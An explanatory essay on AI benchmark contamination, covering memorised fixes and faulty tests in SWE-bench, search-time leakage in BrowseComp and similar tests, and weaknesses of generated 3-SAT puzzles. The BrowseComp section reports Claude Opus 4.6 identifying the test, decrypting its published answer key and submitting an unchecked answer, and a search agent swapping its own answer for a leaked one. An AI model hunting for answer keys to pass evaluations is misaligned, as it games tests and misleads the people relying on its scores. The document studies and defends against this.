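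Some SWE-bench issues include a solution. *What's in a Benchmark?* cites an analysis of 251 attempts by one early system, in which about a third of the issues contained the complete fix. Brand and Denain don't consider this a flaw, because real bug reports often suggest a fix. A score then partly measures whether a model can recognise and apply good advice, which is useful but easier than finding the fix.

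### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined whether the remaining problems were too hard or faulty. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one.

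They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation that the task doesn't specify | 35.5% |
| Tests check extra features that the task doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

An example of the first kind comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation` that the task never mentions, so a correct solution without a function of that name fails before any test runs. An example of the second kind comes from SymPy, where one pull request fixed three separate bugs. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

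The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found difficult, so it overstates how common faults are in the whole test. It amounts to 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. That is still more than Brand and Denain's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. They extrapolated that estimate from 40 problems that none of five leading systems could solve, 14 of which they judged invalid.

### When a test requires knowledge of the published fix

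A faulty test should hold every model back equally, unless some models already know the missing detail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and one of them, from Django, shows how this can happen.

Django has a feature for editing several database records on one web page. The issue was a request for a way to stop people from creating new records on such a page. A programmer could add an on/off option for this and call it `can_create`, `allow_new` or almost anything else, but the hidden tests turn it on using the name `edit_only`. Python reports an error when code uses an option that doesn't exist, so a solution with any other name fails, even if it works as requested.

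GPT-5.2 had learned about the `edit_only` option from later versions of Django, which already contained the fix, so it didn't have to guess the name from the issue's mention of an "edit only" view. Its written reasoning includes the sentence "There is also `edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2." It also reasoned that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

GPT-5.2 still had to write working code rather than copy an answer, but it remembered the name, the one detail that nobody could derive from the task. As the score formula in the first section implies, exposure adds most on items that a model would otherwise fail. Remembering the fix for an easy bug with sound tests adds little, while remembering the name here can turn an almost certain failure into a pass. A small amount of exposure therefore raises a score much more when tests are faulty. This effect grows as models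 improve, because faulty items make up more and more of what they still fail.

### Fixes that models could recite

OpenAI also tested how much of the 500 problems GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorized. GPT-5 prompted each model about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out details. Because GPT-5 had access to the gold patch, another model checked whether its prompts had revealed too much in the strongest cases. All three tested models reproduced fixes or exact details of the task description for some problems.

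Some of the published examples are more convincing than others. GPT-5.2 received part of an issue about a needless database query when a username is missing, and produced the exact line that fixes it, `if username is None or password is None`. A good programmer might write something similar from the hint, although the password check is harder to guess. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced several lines from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, including a comment. The fix deleted those lines, so they were already in every older copy of Astropy. Opus had clearly memorized the old code, but it may have inferred from the question that the fix removed it.

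Given only an item's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash described the problem (Django accepted usernames ending in a line break) and gave the fix with the correct line numbers. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z` in two places, because in Python `$` also matches just before a final line break. The identification number contains no hint of this fix, which is short enough to remember easily.

OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 fixes each model could recite. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate this for the models they tested. They showed each model the issue piece by piece, without the code, while human experts judged whether its replies contained details it hadn't been given. Every model showed clear signs of exposure on more than 65% of the problems, and recalled parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%. The 65% includes cases where a model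 only named the right file or function, which doesn't require remembering the fix.

### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

A model that knows where a bug is has already done part of the work. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, but none of the code, and asked which file needed changing. These are the results for OpenAI's o3, which did best on SWE-bench Verified:

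| Source of the issues | Correct file named |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% |
| Other SWE-bench items | 69% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 59% |
| Issues from other popular Python projects | 55% |

Some issues mention the file, but without those issues o3 still scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified and 47% on the other projects. All ten models did better on SWE-bench Verified than on the newer issues or the other projects.

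Someone who has worked with Django for years could often name the right file too, so a high score alone doesn't show that a model has memorised the issue. The drop from 76% to 59% within the same projects is stronger evidence of memorisation, because knowing how a project is organised should help with new issues as well. But the screeners had chosen the Verified issues for their clarity, which makes the right file easier to find, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with memory.

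Liang and colleagues found better evidence by deleting the functions that needed fixing and asking models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. In Claude Opus 4's versions for SWE-bench Verified, 35% of the five-token sequences also appeared in the real fixed code, compared with 18% for the newer issues from the same projects. Clearer issues can't easily explain why a model's code would match the original programmer's wording.

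A model can memorise a fix and still fail the test. *BenchChecker* (2026) describes cases in which a model put a memorised fix in the wrong place because it had misjudged where the bug was.

### Renaming everything in a project

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much familiarity adds to the scores. They disguised the code much as researchers had disguised Blocksworld. A program renamed the project's files and functions, so that `QuerySet`, a well-known part of Django, became `LedgerSuite` everywhere. They also reworded the issue, reordered the functions within files and rewrote some of the code near the bug without changing what it did. The bug stayed the same, and they marked the solutions with the original tests.

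| Model and problems | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the 300 problems with the strongest signs of exposure | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 problems newer than the model | 17.3% | 17.3% |

Most of the loss came from the new names. Rewording the issue did not change the scores of the two GPT models and lowered DeepSeek-v4-Flash's by two points. The models also had to search more. In one Django problem, a model needed 37 actions to reach a fix with the original names and 217 to reach the same fix with the new ones.

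The last row is meant to show that the disguise doesn't itself make problems harder. Its problems come from *SWE-rebench* (2025), which describes an automated system for turning recent GitHub issues into test items. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 of the 110 problems. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise reduced its successes by about a quarter. A similar reduction here would be four or five problems, which chance could easily hide.

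Even if the disguise is harmless on unfamiliar code, the drop reflects general familiarity with the code as well as memorised fixes. A programmer who knew Django well would also lose time if someone renamed every part of it. This familiarity is closer to method exposure, since it helps with any Django bug. It's a real advantage for someone who works on Django, but a company with its own private code can't count on it, so 35.6% may be a better guide than 46.8% to how GPT-5.4-mini would do on similar bugs there.

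### SWE-bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, tried to avoid these problems with a new test from Scale AI, the company that had commissioned GSM1k. It has 1,865 larger problems, whose reference solutions change an average of 107 lines of code in four files. They fall into three groups:

| Part | Problems | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can download them |
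| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale AI keeps them private |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private projects from start-ups | Scale AI publishes only the scores |

The open-source projects all have *copyleft* licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a program built from the code to share it under the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code, but they gave no evidence that it does. They also added a list of requirements to each problem and, where needed, the names of the functions that the tests use. That would have solved the `edit_only` problem.

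Developers can't adjust their models to the held-out problems, which they have never seen. But the underlying projects are public, so a model may still have trained on the code and its fixes. Only the commercial code is private. According to Scale Labs, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public problems and 17.8% on the commercial ones. Exposure could explain this gap, but so could differences between the two kinds of software. The held-out set resembles the public one, so it would allow a fairer comparison, but Deng and colleagues reserved it for later checks and published no scores for it.

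When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It had questioned models about both benchmarks and found that leaks from SWE-bench Pro were rarer and less serious, and that no model could recite a complete fix. But *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points to a footnote in OpenAI's April announcement of GPT-5.5 that acknowledges evidence of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic attached a similar note to its results for Claude Opus 4.7.

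### Audits of SWE-bench Pro's grading

The grading was a bigger problem. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's recommendation, reports an audit of 100 random problems, done with help from Claude. The most common fault was overly lenient tests. In one problem, users should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one. Another problem requires a wrong answer. An operator should return "true" when a value is not in a list, but the test expects "false" for the number 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, because the benchmark's makers copied the test from a version of the software that still contained the bug.

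In May, the data company Datacurve published its own audit while launching a competing benchmark, DeepSWE. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve found wrong verdicts in about a third of the attempts it reviewed. According to ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026), the audit covered 30 random problems, with ten model configurations making three attempts at each. The sample is small despite its 900 attempts, because one bad test can spoil all 30 attempts at a problem.

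OpenAI's much larger audit in July, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, came to a similar conclusion. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems. AI agents then examined these under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers independently reviewed each one. The agents and the researcher judged 200 problems broken (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers 249 (34.1%). Some tests were too strict or too lenient, and some task descriptions were incomplete or misleading. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the task asks for one space but the hidden test requires two. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

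By then, the best public score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means solving 587 of the 731 problems. If 200 are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, but the agent review found such tests in only 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 problems, and the engineers found them in 9.4%, or about 69. Even if the model passed all of those, it must also have passed at least 26 problems with other faults by the first count, or 36 by the second. It may have guessed what the tests required from the style of the surrounding code, or it may have remembered the requirements, and the score alone can't show which.

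SWE-bench Pro remains in use, but its scores depend heavily on who runs the test. In November 2026, the best score that the software company Morph (2026) listed under Scale AI's standard conditions was 61.5%, by the model Muse Spark 1.1. The best it listed from developers' own runs was 89.9%, by Claude Opus 5.5. Part of the gap comes from differences in the models and in their *scaffolds*, the software that lets a model open files, edit code and run programs. Brand and Denain found that a good scaffold could raise scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 20%.

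Newer tests use problems written specifically for testing. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) keeps 76 of its 100 problems private. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's 113 problems are also original, their solutions were never added to the public projects, and hand-written tests check what the program does rather than how it is written. DeepSWE's reference solutions add an average of 668 lines of code, and the agents have no internet access. GPT-5.5 still solved 70% of the problems when the test came out in May 2026. Because there were no published fixes for it to remember, most of that score must reflect real programming ability.

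## Web research questions whose answers can be looked up during the test

DeepSWE could keep its agents offline because fixing a program doesn't require web access. Tests of web research can't do this, since searching is the skill they measure. The best-known one is BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025. It has 1,266 questions on subjects such as history, science and entertainment.

### Writing a question backwards

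BrowseComp's writers started from a fact and worked backwards to a question. In a made-up example, a writer might start from *The Salt Ledger*, a 1987 novel narrated by a lighthouse keeper. It is the only book by a dentist whose home town lost its bridge in a flood in 1931. The writer then leaves out the title, blurs the details, and asks, "Which novel of the 1980s, narrated by a lighthouse keeper, is the only book by a dentist from a town that lost its bridge to a flood between the world wars?"

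Anyone who knows the title can confirm it within minutes from a review, an obituary of the author and a page of local history. But no single search finds the title, because hundreds of novels may involve lighthouse keepers, most pages about them don't mention the author's day job, and the page about the flood doesn't mention the novel. This is the same asymmetry of verification, except that the hard part is searching rather than calculating. The clues can't prove that no other novel fits, so graders compare each answer with a key.

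*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that the makers also tested the questions on ChatGPT, with and without web access, and on an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research. None of these systems could solve them at the time.

### Finding the test instead of the answer

Several of the mathematics and programming tests in the last two sections relied on problems newer than a model's training cutoff. Using new problems doesn't help if the model can search the web during the test. If someone posts the question about the novel and its answer on Monday, an agent that takes the test on Tuesday can find both, even if its training ended a year earlier. The agent may find them without looking for them, because a page that quotes the question will match its search terms better than any page about novels or floods.

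Researchers call this *search-time contamination*. Han, Mankikar and colleagues from Scale AI measured it in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), using three tests that predate BrowseComp. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-written questions from more than a hundred fields, SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and GPQA has 448 graduate-level science questions, each of which the agents attempted four times. They tested three search agents from the company Perplexity and counted how often an agent retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets:

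| Test | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| GPQA | 2.3% | 1.9% | 4.2% |

The official copies of HLE and GPQA on Hugging Face require users to request access, but other people had uploaded copies without this restriction. In one HLE run, Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer, compared it with the answer in one of these copies, and submitted the copy's answer.

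On HLE, Sonar Deep Research scored about 20 points higher on the questions it had found a copy of than on the rest, and Sonar Pro scored more than 10 points higher. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15 points. Since they made up only 3.4% of HLE, that drop lowers the overall score by about half a point. The researchers point out that even small differences can matter at the top of the rankings, where OpenAI's o3 was only 2.2 points ahead of its o4-mini.

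Most of what the agents gained from searching came from sites other than Hugging Face. Web access roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on HLE, and blocking Hugging Face removed only a modest part of that gain. On GPQA, removing web access entirely hardly changed scores, because the agents already knew enough to answer most of the questions they got right.

The check behind these rates covered only web addresses, so it missed copies on other sites and did not confirm that a page showed the answer. The rates also depend on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

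Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, checked the contents of the retrieved pages as well as their addresses. They tested Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research on medical questions, many of which come from old examinations and appear on revision sites and forums. On MedMCQA, the most exposed test, the agent found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its provisional answers were right 19% of the time just before it found the explicit answer and 79% just after. Retrieving a page whose address merely suggested a link to the test did not reliably help.

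Finding the answer often made little difference to strong systems' scores. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages that contained both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical test, but it scored 99% with web access and 97% without it. The weaker Tongyi agent had more room to improve on a sample of 149 HLE questions, where Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination raised scores by up to 4%. But they detected an explicit answer in only three of those runs, so unless they missed others, copied answers can account for at most two percentage points.

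### Claude Opus 4.6 and the BrowseComp answers

In March 2026, Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6 after finding that some answers came from test materials on the web. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives scores for a single agent and for a group in which a coordinating agent divided the work among several others, which could search the web and run code. An improved check flagged 3 of the 1,266 answers from the single agent (0.24%) and 11 from the group (0.87%). A group can search more widely and so has more opportunities to come across test materials, but with such small counts, some of the difference could be chance.

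In two of the 11 cases, the model worked out which test it was taking. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that the model first made hundreds of unsuccessful searches, in one case processing about 30 million tokens from dozens of sites in twelve languages. The question was so oddly specific that the model suspected it came from a test. It went through the tests it knew of, identified BrowseComp and obtained the answers. BrowseComp's makers had encrypted the answers but published the key beside them. The model confirmed one of the two answers with an ordinary web search and submitted the other without checking it.

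The model tried the same thing on 16 other questions but ran into technical obstacles. In four cases, its search for the test kept it from giving a usable answer. Anthropic hadn't told the model to stay away from test materials and doesn't regard the episode as a security problem. Still, the episode raised concerns about how far a model might go to complete a task.

The effect on the score was small. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran the 11 questions, and the model got 8 right. Its score fell by three questions, from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the single agent, Anthropic marked the three flagged answers as wrong, which lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%. This takes less work than a new run but is harsher, because the model might have found some of those answers without the leaked sources.

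Anthropic also found that later agents can come across the searches of earlier ones. Some shopping sites automatically create a permanent page for every search someone enters, so when an agent types part of a BrowseComp question into one of these sites, its query becomes a public page that search engines can list. One agent recognised what had happened and noted that "Multiple AI agents have previously searched for this same puzzle".

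Such pages may not contain answers, but they can reveal how earlier agents broke the question down and which answers they suspected. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on LessWrong, compares them to the scent trails ants leave for each other. The post argues that the traces will build up with every run of the test, and that agents working on the same question are likely to find them because they tend to run similar searches. An agent that finds many traces may also conclude that it is taking a test. Nobody has measured whether the traces improve scores.

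### Blocking pages and reading transcripts

The cheapest remedy is a list of sites and search terms that the agent may not use. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, blocked Hugging Face dataset pages, GitHub repositories and any address or search containing a test's name. They compared the BrowseComp scores of five open models with and without these and other safeguards, such as denying agents access to answer files stored on the same computer:

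| Model | Runs with leakage | Accuracy on those runs, before and after blocking | Overall accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% | 63.4% → 58.3% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% | 68.6% → 65.9% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% | 70.2% → 69.6% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% | 64.2% → 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% | 71.3% → 70.8% |

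Blocking the leaks left the models in the same order but changed the gaps between them. Agents-A1 was less than a point behind Apodex-mini before and almost six points behind afterwards. Apodex-mini lost almost nothing because it could answer most of its leaked questions anyway.

A blocking list makes the test a little less realistic, since GitHub also holds much that an honest researcher might need. It also covers only the sources its makers have thought of. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Tongyi found the answer on Chegg, a homework-help site. Anthropic had to extend its own list after the Opus 4.6 episode. A list of addresses also can't keep up with shopping sites that create a new page for every search.

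Evaluators can instead let the agent search freely and read the transcripts afterwards. This keeps the test realistic but takes much more work. For Opus 4.6's run on HLE, Anthropic used a blocklist and also reviewed all 2,500 transcripts, each up to 3 million tokens long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read them and flagged suspicious ones, which people then checked. A better version of the review later caught three cases that the first had missed, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. Wang and colleagues' automatic detector missed about a sixth of the leaks that people had found on one medical test.

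Outsiders often can't do such a review. Users of the commercial research agents that Wang and colleagues tested see a final report and a list of pages, but not the searches and reasoning in between.

### Searching a fixed collection of documents

The third remedy replaces the live web with a fixed set of documents. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, built one for BrowseComp, which had published questions and answers but no supporting pages. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question and its answer and asked it to find pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then checked the pages, spending at least 20 minutes looking for replacements when evidence was missing. The work took them more than 400 hours, and only 830 of the 1,266 questions were kept.

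A collection of only supporting pages would be too easy to search, so the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, ran these through Google and added the results as distractions. For the example about the novel, the distractions might be pages about other lighthouse novels and other floods. The collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of about 6 supporting pages and 76 distracting ones per question.

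Because every agent searches the same documents, evaluators can also measure how much the search tool matters. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with a traditional keyword search and 70.1% with a newer tool that matches passages by meaning. GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% with the keyword search, but 93.5% when given the supporting pages. So nearly all the difficulty is in finding the pages, as BrowseComp's makers intended.

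The test loses some realism, however. A hundred thousand documents are a tiny part of the web, and the researchers chose them because they were related to the questions. They also dropped every question for which they couldn't gather the evidence, and these may have been among the hardest. In the main tests, agents saw only the first 512 tokens of each document. Letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its score with the newer search tool from 35.4% to 43.6%.

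To test whether the collection's size mattered, Chen and colleagues added web pages until it was nearly 100 times as large. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the newer search tool and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with keyword search. The newer tool still did better, but the researchers tested only two weak models, so we can't infer much about how a strong agent would perform. *CORE* (2026) has since made the setting more realistic by using a version of the test with 553 million documents from a web collection that other people had assembled for a different purpose. Its makers had to drop any question unless they could support every step from that collection.

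Limiting which documents an agent can search can also fail to prevent leaks if the test questions came from those documents. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu, an agent that seems to search selected sources such as the medical database PubMed. It found no leaked answers to 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

### Answers the model already knows

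A model can still answer from memory when its searches are limited by a blocking list or a fixed collection. When Pang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the BrowseComp questions without web access, it answered up to 28% of them, while a group of much smaller open models averaged 1.5%. Pang and colleagues attribute GPT-5.5's result to its broad knowledge, though it may also have seen some of the questions and answers in training.

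With web access, such a model can guess an answer and check it with a few searches. In the example, a model that had read about *The Salt Ledger* could start with the title and look up the author in minutes. Checking a guess this way is a useful ability, but it skips the long search that the question was supposed to require.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tries to prevent this with 335 questions about facts published in the 90 days before its makers built the test, leaving out widely reported events. No agent answered more than 2% of them without searching. With searching, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, but that may be partly because recent, obscure facts appear on fewer pages. The questions will become less useful as newer models train on those facts, and the questions themselves are already on Hugging Face. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) addresses this by using a program to write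 questions from recent web pages. It has produced 400 in English and 400 in Chinese so far, and its makers plan to replace any that become too widely known.

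## Newly generated puzzles from NP-complete problems

A program that writes questions from web pages, like EvoBrowseComp's, needs a supply of new pages and has to store the answers. A program that generates puzzles from NP-complete problems needs only random numbers, and it doesn't have to store answers because a verifier can check any answer against the puzzle itself. A test maker can generate a fresh set for every test, so no model can have memorised the answers. But making puzzles that are both new and hard is difficult, and developers can train their models on puzzles from the same generator.

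### Building a 3-SAT puzzle

In 3-SAT, the solver sets variables to true or false to satisfy every *clause*, a condition on three of the variables. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato et al., 2025) presents this as a restaurant order. Each variable is a dish, which the group either orders or leaves out, and each clause is a diner who is happy if at least one of three preferences is met. Ada, for example, is happy if the group orders pie, leaves out burgers or leaves out ravioli. The solver has to find an order that makes everyone happy.

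A generator for such puzzles works like this:

1. Choose the number of dishes, n, and the number of diners, m.
2. For each diner, draw three different dishes at random and toss a coin for each one to decide whether the diner likes it.
3. Make sure that a solution exists. One way is to run a *SAT solver*, a program built for such problems, and throw the puzzle away if it has no solution. The other is to *plant* a solution, which means choosing an order before step 2 and redrawing any diner whom it would leave unhappy.
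4. Write the preferences out as text and give them to the model.
5. Check the model's order by going through the diners one at a time. With 100 diners, this takes at most 300 look-ups.

### The critical ratio of clauses to variables

The puzzle's difficulty depends on the number of diners per dish. An order chosen by coin tosses leaves a diner unhappy only if it goes against all three of their preferences, and the chance of that is 1/8. With n dishes and m diners, there are 2ⁿ possible orders, and on average 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ of them make everyone happy. For ten dishes and ten diners, that is about 269 of the 1,024 orders. With 43 diners it is about 3, and with 110 diners almost every puzzle is impossible.

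When there are few diners, many orders work and a solver soon finds one. When there are very many, their preferences clash so quickly that the solver can soon prove that no order works. The hard puzzles lie in between. For large random formulas, the chance that a solution exists drops sharply from almost 1 to almost 0 at about 4.27 clauses per variable, and solvers take longest near that ratio. (The formula for the average number of solutions would put the drop at 5.19, but a few puzzles with a huge number of solutions pull the average up.)

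Hazra and colleagues tested five language models on about 5,000 formulas with up to ten variables and ratios from 1 to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 did well at low and high ratios, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near the critical ratio. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the five, did better in the hard region than the others did in the easy ones. An earlier version of the study, *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2024), had concluded from similar results for GPT-4 that language models can't truly reason. After testing R1, the researchers wrote that it showed signs of having learned to reason.

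A computer can solve a ten-variable formula almost instantly, though, by trying all 1,024 assignments. Part of the dip may come from guessing. At a ratio of 1, random guesses solve about 26% of ten-variable puzzles, compared with 0.3% near the critical ratio. At a ratio of 11, a model that always answers "impossible" is nearly always right. Hazra and colleagues found that the weaker models were more accurate on formulas with a larger share of working assignments, while R1's accuracy hardly depended on it. So the evidence that R1 searches systematically is stronger than the evidence, from the dip in their scores, that the other models can't reason.

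### How a planted solution gives itself away

Planting is convenient because the test maker never has to solve the puzzle. But it leaves a statistical trace.

Suppose that the planted order includes pie, burgers and ravioli, and consider a diner with opinions on these three dishes. There are eight possible combinations of likes and dislikes, and each dish is liked in four and disliked in four. The generator rejects only the combination in which the diner dislikes all three, so each dish is liked in four of the remaining seven and disliked in three. A dish that the planted order leaves out is instead disliked more often than it is liked. So a solver can count the likes and dislikes for each dish and order the dishes with more likes.

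Each mention of a dish points the right way with probability 4/7, so the majority of many mentions is more reliable than a single one. In a puzzle with 100 dishes and 427 diners, each dish gets about 13 mentions. Setting each dish the way most of its mentions point matches the planted order on about 70 dishes, compared with 50 for guessing. With 2,000 diners, it matches on about 87. *On the random satisfiable process* (2008) proves a related result for dense random formulas that have a solution. With high probability, the share of variables on which this majority vote differs from any solution shrinks exponentially as the number of clauses per variable grows.

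The vote doesn't usually solve the puzzle by itself, but it gives a solver a good place to start. A trained system can also discover it without help. *Concept Learning in the Wild* (2024) examines NeuroSAT, a neural network that learned to solve such formulas, and finds that the network's first guess is the majority vote on both planted and ordinary formulas.

Achlioptas, Jia and Moore, in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, suggest planting two opposite solutions at once, so that each dish in one order is missing from the other. The generator then has to reject both the diner who dislikes all three dishes and the one who likes all three. In the six remaining combinations, each dish is liked three times and disliked three times, so counting likes and dislikes no longer gives clues to the solutions. The resulting puzzles appear to be much harder, but the evidence for this is partly experimental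 and doesn't rule out a cleverer way to find the solutions.

A test maker can avoid planting a solution by generating formulas at random and keeping those for which a SAT solver finds one. But this limits the test to puzzles the solver can solve.

### Gauss and his teacher

In 1995, the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo used a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss to discuss whether someone can produce problems that are hard for everyone else, together with their solutions. As a boy, Gauss is supposed to have astonished his teacher by adding up the numbers from 1 to 100 almost at once. In Impagliazzo's sequel, the teacher, Professor Grouse, is obsessed with revenge and tries to humiliate Gauss in front of the class with a problem the boy can't solve. Grouse also has to show the class a solution, or he will look no cleverer than Gauss.

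Grouse needs more than P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some NP problems have no fast solution method. The hard cases might be so rare that he would never find one. Or he might find them easily but only without their solutions, in which case neither he nor Gauss could solve them.

He needs a *one-way function*. Such a function is quick to compute, but given a typical output, it is hard to find any input that produces it. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a likely example, because nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product.

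Grouse needs a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Suppose he has a fast procedure that turns coin tosses into a hard problem and its solution. A second function takes the same coin tosses and gives only the problem. If Gauss could reverse this function, he could find coin tosses that lead to his problem, run Grouse's procedure on them and read off a solution. Since the problem is hard, he can't do this, so the function is one-way. Conversely, if Grouse has a one-way function, he can choose a secret input, compute the output and ask Gauss for an input that gives it. *Average-Case Complexity*, a survey of the field, describes problems of this kind and notes that all of cryptography relies on them. Nobody knows whether P ≠ NP would guarantee that one-way functions exist.

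A generator that plants solutions is the kind of procedure Grouse wants. If its puzzles are hard, the generator is a one-way function, so designing one is a form of cryptography. Majority vote is an attack on one of these designs.

Test makers have an easier task than Grouse in some ways. They need puzzles that some models can solve and others can't, whereas no model should be able to solve a good cryptographic puzzle. They also don't have to know a solution in advance. They could set a formula near the critical ratio that nobody has solved, and a verifier could still check any answer. But if every model failed, they couldn't tell whether the formula was hard to solve or had no solution.

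### How scores fall as the puzzles grow

In practice, most test makers guarantee a solution and make the puzzles harder by making them bigger. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (NPPC), built generators and verifiers for 25 NP-complete problems, including 3-SAT, subset sum and the travelling salesman problem (finding a short round trip through a list of cities). They tested ten models on 12 of these problems, mostly at ten levels of difficulty with 90 puzzles per level. These are some of the average scores for 3-SAT:

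| Variables | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 94% |
| 20 | 99% | 72% | 62% | 43% |
| 40 | 91% | 71% | 19% | 1% |
| 60 | 64% | 30% | 8% | 0% |
| 80 | 13% | 12% | 2% | 0% |

The scores clearly separate the models, and memorised answers can't explain them. But they don't measure how well the models handle hard search problems, because every 3-SAT puzzle in NPPC has a clause-to-variable ratio of 1, far below 4.27. At this ratio, about 40% of the variables never appear or appear only as "likes" or only as "dislikes". A solver can set these variables to suit all the clauses that mention them, cross those clauses out and repeat. This usually solves the puzzle without guessing. With 80 variables, the main difficulty is keeping track of 240 preferences without a slip.

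NPPC's generator for subset sum has a similar weakness. At level 10, it draws 200 numbers of at most 2,000. There are 2²⁰⁰ subsets, but their sums can't exceed 400,000, so a program can go through the numbers one by one and record which sums it can reach. That takes at most 80 million steps, or a few seconds. A problem can be NP-complete even though most of the instances a generator produces are easy for a computer.

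Yang and colleagues emphasise that NPPC can push leading models' scores below 10%. But they adjusted the difficulty scale so that models would score above 90% at level 1 and below 10% at level 10, which means the low scores at the top partly reflect where they ended the scale. DeepSeek-R1's written attempts are more informative. It sometimes gave up and guessed, and on one graph problem its output suggested that the solution to the worked example in the prompt might also fit the new puzzle.

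Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested more broadly in *BeyondBench*, running 101 models on 44 tasks. On their ten hardest tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56%, Qwen2.5-72B 33% and Llama 3.3 70B 27%. They describe these tasks as NP-complete, but the list includes the Tower of Hanoi, which can be solved with a simple procedure, and matrix-chain multiplication, which a standard algorithm solves quickly. The logic formulas have only three to eight variables, so each has at most 256 assignments to try.

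Srivastava and colleagues argue that contamination is negligible because each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible puzzles. This rules out many exact copies in the training data, but the puzzles can still be mostly variants of a few. For the Tower of Hanoi, their generator labels the three pegs with letters of the alphabet, which alone gives 26 × 25 × 24 = 15,600 versions of every puzzle, all with the same solution apart from the labels. A model that has memorised one version only has to change the labels to solve the others.

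### MathConstraint

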